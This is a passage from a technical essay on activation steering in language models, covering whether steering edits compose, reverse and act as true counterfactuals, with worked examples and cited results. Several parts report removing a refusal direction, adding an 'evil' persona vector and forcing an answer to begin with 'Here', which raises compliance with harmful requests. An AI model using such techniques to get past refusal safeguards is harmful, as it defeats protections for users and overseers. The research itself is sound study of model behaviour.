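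Azizi and colleagues show that the main part of the curvature can never be negative, so it raises the loss whichever way we steer. They call the directions where it is greatest "sharp", and they measured these directions for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The 15 sharpest directions contained only 1–5% of a typical steering vector's squared length. When they steered using only the part of the vector in those directions, 53–100% of inputs ended up on the wrong side, depending on the model, behaviour and layer.

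That range is less bad than it sounds, because the measure counts an input as wrong if an undesired first word is more probable than a desired one, and doesn't subtract the model's preference before steering. By this measure, steering in random directions also failed on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions. Only the 100% for refusal in Llama stands out from those rates.

Their refusal experiment is better evidence, because it includes the unsteered model. The vector was supposed to make the models refuse more harmful requests:

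| Requests refused | Unsteered | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Added without its sharp part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 78% | 44% | 68% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 | 62% | 24% | 38% | 74–76% |

Adding and subtracting the vector both reduced refusals, as we would expect if the squared term dominates. On sycophancy, subtracting the vector gave worse results than adding it in 6 of 10 conditions.

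The refusal experiment used a coefficient of 5. At a coefficient of 3, with a language model as the judge instead of keyword matching, subtracting the vector at the same layer of Qwen cut refusals from 94% to 24%, so the vector's sign was correct in that setting. The different scoring makes the figures hard to compare, but a sign that is correct at one strength evidently need not be correct at another. Checking the sign requires an unsteered run and runs at several strengths in each direction, because a single pair at $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is not enough.

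### Why no prompt reproduces a steered activation

The remaining way to reverse an edit is to give the steered output back to the model as new input and steer in the opposite direction. For example, a model rewrites a casual letter while a vector steers it towards formality, then rewrites the formal letter while steered towards casualness. The second run receives only the text from the first, so it matters whether that text preserves the effect of the steering.

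*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, so the map from prompts to activations is one-to-one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that strict invertibility also requires the map to be onto, meaning that every activation comes from some prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered activations almost surely don't come from any prompt.

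Part of the reason is that a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context has finitely many prompts, while activations lie in a continuous space, so almost no point in that space corresponds to a prompt. But steering vectors come from the model's own activations, so adding one could still produce another prompt's activation. In the simplest method, adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to the activation for "Hate" gives the activation for "Love".

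The theorem for ordinary steering vectors therefore assumes that the vector is a difference of averages, with at least two prompts on each side, and that the prompts vary in length and wording. The proof fixes an original prompt $s$ and a candidate $s'$, and looks at the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other, as a function of the model's weights $\Theta$:

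$$g(\Theta) = \big\| \tilde a_s(\Theta) - a_{s'}(\Theta) \big\|^2$$

If the network's components are smooth enough (GELU, a common choice, qualifies), $g$ is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $\theta^2 - 1$ is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly either. To rule out $g$ being zero everywhere, it is enough to find one setting of the weights where it isn't zero. Mishra and colleagues construct one by switching off most of the network, so that the activations depend only on a few chosen tokens or positions. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of producing a match, and because there are finitely many prompts to consider, the probability of a match with any of them is also zero. Nikolaou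 and colleagues had already shown that a finite number of ordinary training steps doesn't push the weights onto a set with no volume.

A vector designed to match another prompt's activation, like the one from "Hate" to "Love", can succeed at one token. A further theorem shows that if the same vector is still applied at the next token, the activations almost surely won't match there.

The theorems concern exact equality between real numbers. They don't cover the rounded numbers computers use, and they don't rule out a prompt whose activation is extremely close to the steered one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so there are many candidates for such a prompt.

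Mishra and colleagues looked for prompts whose activations match steered ones in small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They removed a refusal direction on ten harmful requests and added an "evil" persona vector on ten other questions. They then used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position in turn until one matches. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. This test was fairly easy to fail, because the first activation depends on only one token and so has only one possible match per token in the vocabulary.

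When they took the nearest token anyway, they recovered the original prompt in most cases, and the model answered it as it would without steering. The steering had not moved the activations towards those of another request.

They also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, Llama often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. A 4-bit version of Llama, which rounds its numbers heavily, also gave no match.

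### What that means for a trip through text

When the model reads the formal letter, its activations come from the text alone, so they differ from the steered activations that produced the letter. Subtracting the steering vector from them gives another steered activation, which almost surely doesn't match the activation for any prompt, including the original letter. Unlike undoing the edit at the same layer, steering back after the model reads the text therefore doesn't recover the original activations.

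The second rewrite can still return the original words even if its activations differ from the original ones. A model that always picks the most probable word will pick "Dear" whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so many different activations lead to the same text. When Mishra and colleagues told Llama to copy a steered answer, it reproduced the text word for word, but its activations at those words differed from the steered ones. If the second rewrite returns the original letter, rereading that letter gives exactly the original activations.

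The theorem therefore doesn't predict whether a round trip through text will succeed, or show that prompts can't produce steered behaviour. Forcing Llama-3.2-1B to begin its answer with "Here" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 16% to 96%, close to the 98% that steering achieved. On a Llama model trained to withstand attacks on its activations, forcing the same opening never worked, while steering still succeeded 91% of the time. Researchers therefore need to test separately for each behaviour whether text can produce the same effect as steering.

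Research that reproduces a prompt's effect by editing activations doesn't contradict the theorem, because most edits aren't the effect of any prompt, even though every prompt's effect is some edit to the activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares runs with and without a prompt, expresses the prompt's effect as a change in activations, and then imitates that change with simpler edits. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can have the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. Their proof covers one layer with the other activations held fixed, and they don't claim a match for the whole model.

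### Is reversibility a fair demand on text?

Text often loses information in the way Joe's capped exam score did. Suppose a polite model ends a letter with "Thanks" 70% of the time and "Cheers" 30%, while a rude one always ends it with "Whatever". You can't tell from "Whatever" which polite ending it replaced. The best possible method would go back to "Thanks" 70% of the time and "Cheers" 30%, and would match the original in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases, so 58% should count as a perfect score.

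Saving the random draws and the original prompt would reproduce the exact wording, but only because the model would repeat its first, unsteered run. Leaving the original letter in the context has the same flaw, since the model can copy it.

A fairer test checks whether reversing the edit recovers the content that the edit didn't need to remove. Making a letter formal shouldn't change its dates, names or claims, so these should be the same after the letter is made formal and then informal again, even if the greeting isn't. Shortening a letter can remove whole paragraphs, and no method can restore a paragraph that the short version leaves out. Before running the test, the researcher has to decide what should survive.

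Such a test also needs a control in which the model rewrites the text twice without steering, so that damage from rewriting alone isn't attributed to steering. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that leading models of early 2026 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 editing interactions. The errors were sparse and severe, but spread evenly they would amount to about 1.4% per interaction.

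Rewriting can also make an edit look more reversible than it is. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row and found that each version came to resemble the one two steps earlier. A steering round trip also takes two steps, so repeated trips could keep returning to much the same text because of this two-step cycle alone.

No published test seems to have put steered text through such a cycle. The closest work is *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* (Filandrianos et al., 2023), which presents a consistency measure for programs that edit text to produce counterfactuals. The measure is modelled on back-translation, which checks a translation by translating it back.

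## Effectiveness: whether the intended attribute changes and others stay put

An edit that does nothing passes the composition and reversibility tests, so steering must also pass an effectiveness test. The chosen attribute must take the requested value and, in a partial intervention, every other attribute must keep the value it had. For coloured digits, we can list the attributes in advance and train a classifier for each. Nobody has such a list for text, and honesty in a text is much harder to measure than hue in an image.

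### Reading an attribute off a text

The cheapest pseudo-oracle for a language model doesn't involve any generated text. The researcher asks a question with two possible answers, one that matches the behaviour ($y^+$) and one that doesn't ($y^-$), and compares the scores, or logits, that the model gives them:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

This difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it can rise while both answers become unlikely. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the matching answer from 0.4 to 0.04 and that of the other answer from 0.4 to 0.01. The difference rises from 0 to about 1.39, but the model would now say something else 95% of the time. As we saw earlier, the difference can also rise because the vector favours an answer's position in the list rather than its meaning. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) use this measure in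 *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* and cite earlier work in which it generally agreed with open-ended text, but they did not check whether their own steered models still write fluently.

Phrase lists and trained classifiers are applied to the output text itself. They seem well suited to refusals, which often contain an apology or "I cannot help", but the list tested in *Genesis Steering* (2026) probably missed refusals that were worded differently. The paper compared this list with a language-model judge on 28,400 responses to benign requests. The judge classified 46.3% as refusals and the list 34.4%. They agreed on 85.2% of responses, while about 13% were refusals only according to the judge and about 1.5% only according to the list.

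On 45,200 responses to harmful requests, the same judge agreed with a trained classifier 94.9% of the time about whether the model had complied. High agreement was easy to reach because compliance was rare. A scorer that labelled every response harmless would have agreed with the classifier 88.5% of the time.

A language-model judge can score almost any attribute, but what it measures depends on its instructions. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a judge of refusals matched a human's labels on 248 of 250 responses. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge classified answers as normal, concept-related or corrupted with 94% accuracy. Both tasks are fairly easy, and when *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared a judge with people on graded scores, the rank correlation was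 only a little over 0.5 for concept presence and 0.19 for fluency.

Those human raters were told to ignore whether the concept belonged in the text, because they otherwise marked down the out-of-place insertions that steering produces. This makes sense for measuring whether the concept is present, but the awkward fit is important evidence about whether the output is a counterfactual. If a bicycle repair guide suddenly mentions a bride, the concept of weddings is present, but the text is hardly what the model would have written had the topic been weddings.

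Text can also be full of a concept's vocabulary without expressing the concept. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, list words that became highly probable under very strong steering. For "humorous" these included "comedic" and "hilarious", and for "lying" they included "thieves" and "truth". But a model can call something hilarious without making a joke, or mention thieves without lying. To find out whether a model is lying, we would have to compare its answers with the facts and with its unsteered answers.

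### A coefficient is not a target value

Even a perfect judge needs to know what value to look for, and a steering coefficient, as noted earlier, doesn't specify one.

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the steering strength that produces a requested trait score. They steer with a small trained network instead of a fixed vector, and control the strength with a setting called flow time. At each of several strengths, the model answers ten questions and a judge scores the trait from 0 to 100. They fit a non-decreasing curve to the average scores, use it to find the strength that matches the requested score, and test that strength on ten new questions. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

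The same procedure would work for an ordinary coefficient. It is necessary because different traits need different flow times to reach the same score. With a further-trained version of the network, a score of 60 took a flow time of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination. Some values could not be reached. Jin and colleagues made 28 requests per model, four for each of seven traits, and only 14 to 22 fell within the range of the fitted curves. Within that range, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points.

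These are errors in an average over many answers, but a counterfactual is a claim about a single answer. An average of 60 could mean that every answer scores 60, or that six in ten score 100 and the rest score 0, in which case no answer meets the request for 60.

We cannot calibrate steering in one setting and scale the result for others. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted curves of effect against strength and found that they are not straight lines through zero. The ratio of a vector's effect in chat to its effect on an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) therefore depends on the steering strength.

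Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly, which helps to explain why the curves bend. In that model, adding $\alpha v$ changes the probability of each next word $z$ in context $c$ to

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) \;\propto\; p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ measures how much more probable the word is in contexts that show the concept than in those that don't. Suppose the model has only three words to choose from, and that each unit of strength multiplies their weights by 1, 5 and 25 before we rescale them to add up to 100%:

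| Strength | "the" | "glad" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| 2 | 10% | 24% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 6.7% | 92.8% |

The probability of "glad" rises and then falls, because "ecstatic" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens to every word except those with the highest and lowest $M$. The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 10% to over 99%, so a judge that scores only joy would give its highest score to a model that can produce little except "ecstatic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that as steering gets stronger, a real transformer's output eventually stops depending on the prompt. A model steered that far resembles the digit generator without an encoder, which nearly always drew the requested digit but kept nothing of the original.

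In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments on eleven language models, the share of answers showing the concept mostly rose along an S-shaped curve as the steering coefficient increased, with exceptions where punctuation dominated the output. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, the trait score instead peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell from the start. The scoring may explain some of the difference, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether the concept was present.

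### How often steering vectors work

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) found that steering shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on some inputs and that some behaviours hardly responded at all. Success depended more on the behaviour's dataset than on the model, and vectors could lose their effect when the prompts changed.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) followed this up by testing Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each dataset, they built vectors from 250 examples and tested them on 500 others, with the logit difference as the measure. They also tried seven variations of the prompts used to build the vectors, for instance adding an instruction or a few worked examples.

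All seven kinds of vector had the intended effect on average. But for about a third of the test questions, steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the other one. The proportion ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. An average can hide this. For example, if two thirds of the questions gain 2 points and the rest lose 1, the average gain is 1 point. Someone who reads each steered answer as a counterfactual would be wrong about the direction of the change for a third of the questions.

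Vectors for the same behaviour could also point in very different directions. The cosine similarity between vectors from different kinds of prompt (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, even though the vectors performed about equally well. If two nearly perpendicular vectors both raise the score for the same behaviour, at most one of them can be the single direction that represents it. They probably differ in what else they change, which the logit difference doesn't measure.

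Braun and colleagues found that a vector is more likely to work when the differences between matching and non-matching examples all point in roughly the same direction, and when the two groups of activations barely overlap along the vector. A longer account of the work, Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that adding a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours the model doesn't represent along a line.

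Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the search for predictors to 38 datasets and six models from three families. They define steerability as the slope of the average logit difference against the coefficient. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio, computed from the examples that produce the vector:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and the denominator is the sum of the activation variances within each group. In one dimension, two groups whose averages are 3 apart and whose variances are both 1 have a ratio of $9/2 = 4.5$. If the variances are both 9, the ratio is 0.5. Across all models and datasets, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76.

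Vector length could explain part of this, because a longer vector raises the ratio and, unless rescaled, also changes the activations more at any given coefficient. But the agreement in direction between individual examples, which doesn't depend on length, predicted steerability nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 in individual models. In artificial data with a known true direction, a high ratio mostly meant that the vector was close to that direction.

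But separating the groups doesn't guarantee an effect on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering had no effect on concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output. Across 24 families of concepts, the paper's predictor had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest effect achieved.

Those results concern whole behaviours. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) attempts the harder task of predicting whether steering will succeed on a particular prompt. Its classifier, trained on 1.4 million labelled texts on 150 concepts, compares the model's activations with and without steering early in the answer. On new concepts, it reached an F1 of about 0.7, averaged over the possible outcomes. That is accurate enough to skip some attempts that are likely to fail, but not to assume that any particular attempt will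 succeed.

### What else changes

Researchers have long recognised that a successful edit should leave other things alone, but they have measured this in different ways. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) call an edit effective if it switches the model's answer, say from "France" to "Italy" after "Rome is in", and faithful if it doesn't affect unrelated words. They measure faithfulness by the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered probabilities of all words, including the two answers. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.6 for "France", 0.3 for "Italy" and 0.1 for everything else. An ideal edit that swaps only the first two probabilities has a divergence of $0.3 \log 2 \approx 0.21$, so the intended change itself makes the edit count as somewhat unfaithful. Comparing only the probabilities of the other words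 would avoid this.

Changes in behaviour can be much less local than that. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, tested five steering methods on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They steered towards less bias, less hallucination or more compliance with harmful requests, and then measured ten other behaviours, including sycophancy, moral judgement and reasoning. Their effectiveness score is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved:

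$$\frac{y^{\text{steered}} - y}{1 - y}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, as does a rise from 90% to 95%, because each closes half the remaining gap to 100%. Entanglement measures how much untargeted behaviours shift.

The most effective method, which projects a direction out of the activations throughout the network, also caused the most entanglement. A variant that replaces the component along that direction with its average among the negative examples, instead of with zero, was less effective but caused notably less entanglement. Siu and colleagues found fairly small changes in reasoning and common misconceptions, which earlier work had usually checked, but larger ones in social behaviours such as sycophancy and in the models' tendency to describe themselves as human-like. A method can therefore seem to leave other attributes unchanged because nobody has measured the ones it changes.

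Conditional steering, which steers only when the prompt resembles the target behaviour, gave most of the best compromises between effectiveness and entanglement. But Siu and colleagues measure entanglement on separate sets of prompts, and conditional steering can lower it by not steering on those prompts. That is valuable in a deployed model, but we can't tell from it whether an answer steered to be less biased also became more flattering, which we would need to know to call that answer a counterfactual.

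In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score some side effects on the steered answers themselves. A judge gives each answer 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so an answer that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the question gets 0. Other tests cover knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. Across 23 methods and two sizes of Gemma 2, stronger steering generally increased both success and side effects. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the answers often expressed the steered concept as well as they did in English, but relevance and fluency suffered more.

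Yang and colleagues give improvements a negative side-effect score, which is reasonable for someone choosing a method. For a counterfactual, an unintended improvement is an error too. If adding "coffee" to a model's activations also made it better at algebra, the edit would have changed more than the intended attribute.

In an image, it is at least possible to mark the part that should stay the same. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) edits pictures with single SAE features, for example to turn a dress red. It starts from a written request and chooses the feature whose most strongly activating image patches best match the request. It then adds the feature's direction only inside the outline of the dress, keeping the prompt and the random noise fixed. One score measures how much better the dress matches "red dress" after the edit, and another measures how much the rest of the picture changed.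 The test set has 1,000 cases covering 100 changes of colour, material, texture and similar attributes.

Subtracting the description "dress" from "red dress" before searching for features makes the search favour redness over dresses. This raised the average target score with all 15 SAEs in each of three generators, but its effect on the rest of the picture was inconsistent. In one generator it increased the change outside the dress with all 15 SAEs, while in another it reduced that change with 14 of them. The edit reaches the background even though Xu and colleagues never apply it there, presumably because later layers mix information from different parts of the picture. In one example, doubling the strength of the edit did not raise the target score and nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

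The target scores are probably somewhat too high. SigLIP 2 both selects the feature and scores the match, so an image that suits its quirks benefits at both steps. Xu and colleagues also report each case at the steering strength that gave the best target score. Neither measure would detect that the dress had become shorter as well as red, because the hem is inside the outline.

### Steering radiology reports

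Language models that write radiology reports are a good test because a report contains separate findings, and a change in any of them matters. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2, which writes a report from a patient's chest X-rays and earlier records. Only 288 features had labels that predicted their activity well. They steered with some of these, adding ten times the feature's direction at every token, and compared the steered and unsteered reports for 7,906 cases. A language model separately scored changes related to the feature's label and all other changes.

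For the best feature, 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. Averaged over features, about 35% of reports did not change. Overall, unintended changes outnumbered intended ones. Some features altered more than half of the reports but had almost no intended effect. One of these, labelled as immediate reporting of findings by telephone, added a collapsed lung to a report that had explicitly ruled one out.

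A feature for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, did better. In one example, the judge gave it the full 1.0 for the intended change and only 0.2 for other changes:

| Finding | Original report | Steered report | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | None | Small, on the left | Yes |
| Base of the left lung | Patchy shadow, perhaps an infection | Faint streaks, perhaps partial collapse; infection not excluded | No |
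| Heart size | Normal | Normal | No |
| Air around the lungs | None | None | No |

The target score is perfect, but adding the effusion wasn't the only change to the report. A possible infection is now mentioned only as a caveat. Bouzid and colleagues point out that effusions and partial collapse of the lung often occur together, and fluid can compress a lung, so some collapse would be legitimate if we let other findings change with the effusion. But an effusion doesn't make an existing infection less likely, so the second row fails even then.

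The judge could also miss such changes. Another feature was supposed to remove comparisons with earlier X-rays, and in the published example the judge found no other change. But the steered report described the outline of the heart as "unremarkable" instead of "unchanged". This alters the medical meaning, because an enlarged heart can be unchanged since the last X-ray but would not be called unremarkable.

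Some of the apparent failures result from how the test is scored. As Bouzid and colleagues note, steering towards effusion should change nothing if a report already describes fluid on both sides, but such a case lowers the success rate. It would be better to separate the cases where the finding was already present and count unchanged reports among them as successes of composition.

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, steered three other radiology models to make them hallucinate less. They switched off SAE features one at a time on 100 X-rays and counted the errors in the resulting reports. During steering, they set the features that seemed to cause errors to zero and doubled those that seemed to prevent them. A composite of four quality scores rose by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% in relative terms. For the first model, RadVLM, they also give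 the number of clinically significant errors on the 3,314 test X-rays:

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 31.5 | 33.2 |
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Missed findings | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| All significant errors | 15,379 | 16,014 |

The steered model reported 21% more findings that weren't there, which is the kind of hallucination one would most want to prevent. The composite still improved because its largest component, GREEN, can rise even when errors increase. GREEN is a language model that compares a report with a radiologist's, and its score is roughly the number of matching findings divided by matches plus errors. A report with 3 matches, 3 missed findings and 2 false ones scores $3/8 = 0.375$. If steering recovers two of the missed findings and adds three false ones, matches rise from 3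 to 5, errors rise from 5 to 6, and the score rises to $5/11 \approx 0.45$.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as more complete reporting with some repetition of stock phrases. The trade-off also appears in single features. Of the 500 they examined at one layer, 80 reduced false findings but increased missed ones when switched off. Using the same features on a second collection of X-rays did reduce total errors, by 713. Missed findings fell by 850, so the other kinds of error must have risen by a combined 137.

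## Holding chance fixed when comparing original and steered outputs

A steered output can differ from the original even when the edit has no effect, because a language model that samples its words at random seldom produces the same text twice. Suppose a model completing "The food was" gives "good" a probability of 0.2, "fine" 0.5 and "awful" 0.3. Two unedited runs would agree on the word only $0.2^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 = 38\%$ of the time. Testing composition by comparing newly sampled texts would therefore produce many failures caused by random sampling, not steering.

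Suppose a vector for praise changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the original run produced "fine", a fresh run of the steered model still has a one in ten chance of producing "awful", as if steering towards praise had made the review harsher. Over thousands of runs these chance differences average out, so fresh samples correctly estimate how often the steered model's output praises the food, which is an interventional result. To find out what this particular review would have been under steering, we have to keep the chance events of the original run and change only the model.

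Always picking the most probable word removes chance, but the steered model then outputs "good" whatever was in the original review. Reusing the random seed comes closer to holding chance fixed, but it works only while both runs use random numbers at the same rate.

### Drawing a word as a contest

Ravfogel and colleagues separate chance from the model with a construction that Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, had proposed for medical decisions. Each word $w$ gets a score, its logit $\ell_w$ plus some noise $g_w$, and the highest score wins:

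$$\text{next word} = \arg\max_w\,(\ell_w + g_w), \qquad g_w = -\log(-\log r_w)$$

The sampler draws $r_w$ at random between 0 and 1, separately for each word and each position in the text. The formula on the right turns these draws into noise with a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the sampler picks each word with exactly its assigned probability. All the randomness is now in $g$, and steering changes only $\ell$.

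The restaurant review shows how this works. Log probabilities can stand in for logits, because the two differ by the same amount for every word:

| | good | fine | awful | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, original model | −1.61 | −0.69 | −1.20 | |
| Log probability, steered model | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 | |
| **First set of noise** | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.20 | |
| Original score | −1.01 | 0.21 | −1.40 | fine |
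| Steered score | 0.09 | −0.30 | −2.50 | good |
| **Second set of noise** | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.80 | |
| Original score | −1.51 | 0.81 | −0.40 | fine |
| Steered score | −0.41 | 0.30 | −1.50 | fine |

Both sets of noise make the original model output "fine", but the steered model would have output "good" with the first set and "fine" with the second. Someone who sees only the word "fine" can't tell which set produced it.

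### Inferring the noise, or recording it

What we can do is draw noise at random from all the sets that would have produced the observed text. Ravfogel and colleagues do this one position at a time:

1. Draw the winning word's score from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_w e^{\ell_w}$, which is zero if we use log probabilities.
2. Draw every other word's score from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that word's own logit and cut off at the winning score, so that the observed word stays ahead.
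3. Subtract the logits. What remains is the noise.

In the first example above, the noise draws were 0.21 for "fine" and −1.01 and −1.40 for the words that were not chosen. The edited model then generates text from the same prompt, continuing from its own previous words, with the inferred noise added at each position. If its text runs longer than the original, the extra positions get fresh noise.

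For a single word we can work out the result over all possible noise. Writing $p$ for the original probabilities and $p'$ for the steered ones, the chance that "fine" wins both contests is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_w \max\!\left(\frac{p_w}{p_{\text{fine}}},\, \frac{p'_w}{p'_{\text{fine}}}\right)} = \frac{1}{2 + 1 + 0.6} \approx 0.28$$

Since the original model outputs "fine" half the time, a review that contained "fine" would still have contained it under steering with a probability of about 56%, and would have contained "good" instead with a probability of 44%. It would never have contained "awful", because "awful" had already ranked below "fine" in the original sample. Steering cut the probability of "awful" to a third of its original value and that of "fine" only to three fifths, so with the same noise "awful" still ranks below "fine".

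With the sampling noise held fixed, a null edit reproduces the original text exactly because it doesn't change the logits. As with restored reconstruction errors, composition then holds by construction, so it isn't evidence in favour of the edit. But it does give later measurements a baseline, because the distance between the two texts is zero unless the edit has an effect.

A researcher who generates the original text doesn't need to infer the noise used to sample it. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the random number generator at each position and regenerate the same noise for the second run. This takes little memory and gives a single counterfactual, whereas inferred noise gives a different one each time the researcher draws it. They edit words in the text, but the method would also work for edits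 to activations.

In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct had written about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up alone and full of regret. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue. With fresh sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for a couple of sentences, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. The name was the only thing changed in that second run, whereas with fresh noise a happy ending might have had nothing to do with the name.

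They also replaced random words in answers to 2,000 real user questions, twice per answer, on Llama and a Ministral model of the same size. At every temperature they tried (temperature sets how random the choice of words is), the rest of the answer stayed closer to the original when they reused the original noise than when they drew fresh noise.

### What the edits changed

Ravfogel and colleagues used the inferred noise to look for side effects. They gave GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, let the unedited model write up to 25 more tokens, and then worked out what an edited model would have written. The edits were of different kinds:

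- Two steering methods, one for truthfulness and one for gender. The second transforms the activations of men's biographies so that their average and spread match those of women's.
- MEMIT, which rewrites a fact by changing some of the model's weights. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved the koala's habitat from Australia to New Zealand. This worked only on GPT2-XL.
- Instruction tuning, for which they simply took the version of LLaMA3-8b that its developers had trained to follow instructions.

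They measured the edit distance, roughly the share of the text that must change to turn one version into the other. Random Wikipedia sentences rarely concern the Louvre, so the distance should have been close to zero. MEMIT was the most precise method, at 10–15%, and the steering vectors and instruction tuning changed more. In five randomly chosen examples for each edited model, each of the two MEMIT edits left four texts unchanged, while steering and instruction tuning changed all five.

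One of the five prompts was about a moth, *Naarda plenirena*:

| Edit | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre to Rome | GPT2-XL | Native to Mexico and Central America | No change |
| Koalas to New Zealand | GPT2-XL | Native to Mexico and Central America | Native to Switzerland and Italy |
| Gender | LLaMA3-8b | Found in Sri Lanka | Found in New Guinea |
| Truthfulness | LLaMA3-8b | Family Crambidae | Family Noctuidae |

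The koala edit seems to have changed what the model says about where animals live more generally. The gender result is harder to justify, since a moth's range has nothing to do with whether a biography is about a man or a woman. Encyclopaedia sentences are not a neutral test for truthfulness, because a vector that makes a model more truthful should change false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues also note that instruction tuning corrected some errors. So part of the distance for the truthfulness and instruction-tuning edits may be the intended effect.

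Edit distance also exaggerates small effects. Once one token differs, the model generates the rest from a different context. If the new version is one token longer, the later sampling noise also no longer lines up with the same parts of the sentence. A 25-token text with one early change can therefore end up mostly different, even though steering only changed one choice between nearly tied tokens.

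On prompts that do concern the edit, the results were mixed. Of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details often changed too. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, but after the edit, a pope founded it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes against the edit because they aren't minimal. That is right for a partial intervention, but if we let the edit's consequences follow, the change of founder could be one of them, since a pope might well have founded a museum in medieval Rome.

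The gender vector did worse at its intended task. Of five sample biographies from GPT2-XL, none gained a female pronoun, and one changed from "she" to "he". Steering also changed one subject's occupation from specialist in school policy to microbiologist.

### Other noise, same probabilities

Gumbel noise is only one way to draw words with given probabilities, and other ways imply different counterfactuals. A sampler could instead lay the words end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and pick the word at a random point. The order of the words doesn't affect how often each is picked, but it does affect the counterfactual, which is the word at the same point after steering changes the lengths.

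For a review that said "fine", the steered model would have said:

| How the sampler works | good | fine | awful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| Line, in the order good, fine, awful | 80% | 20% | 0% |
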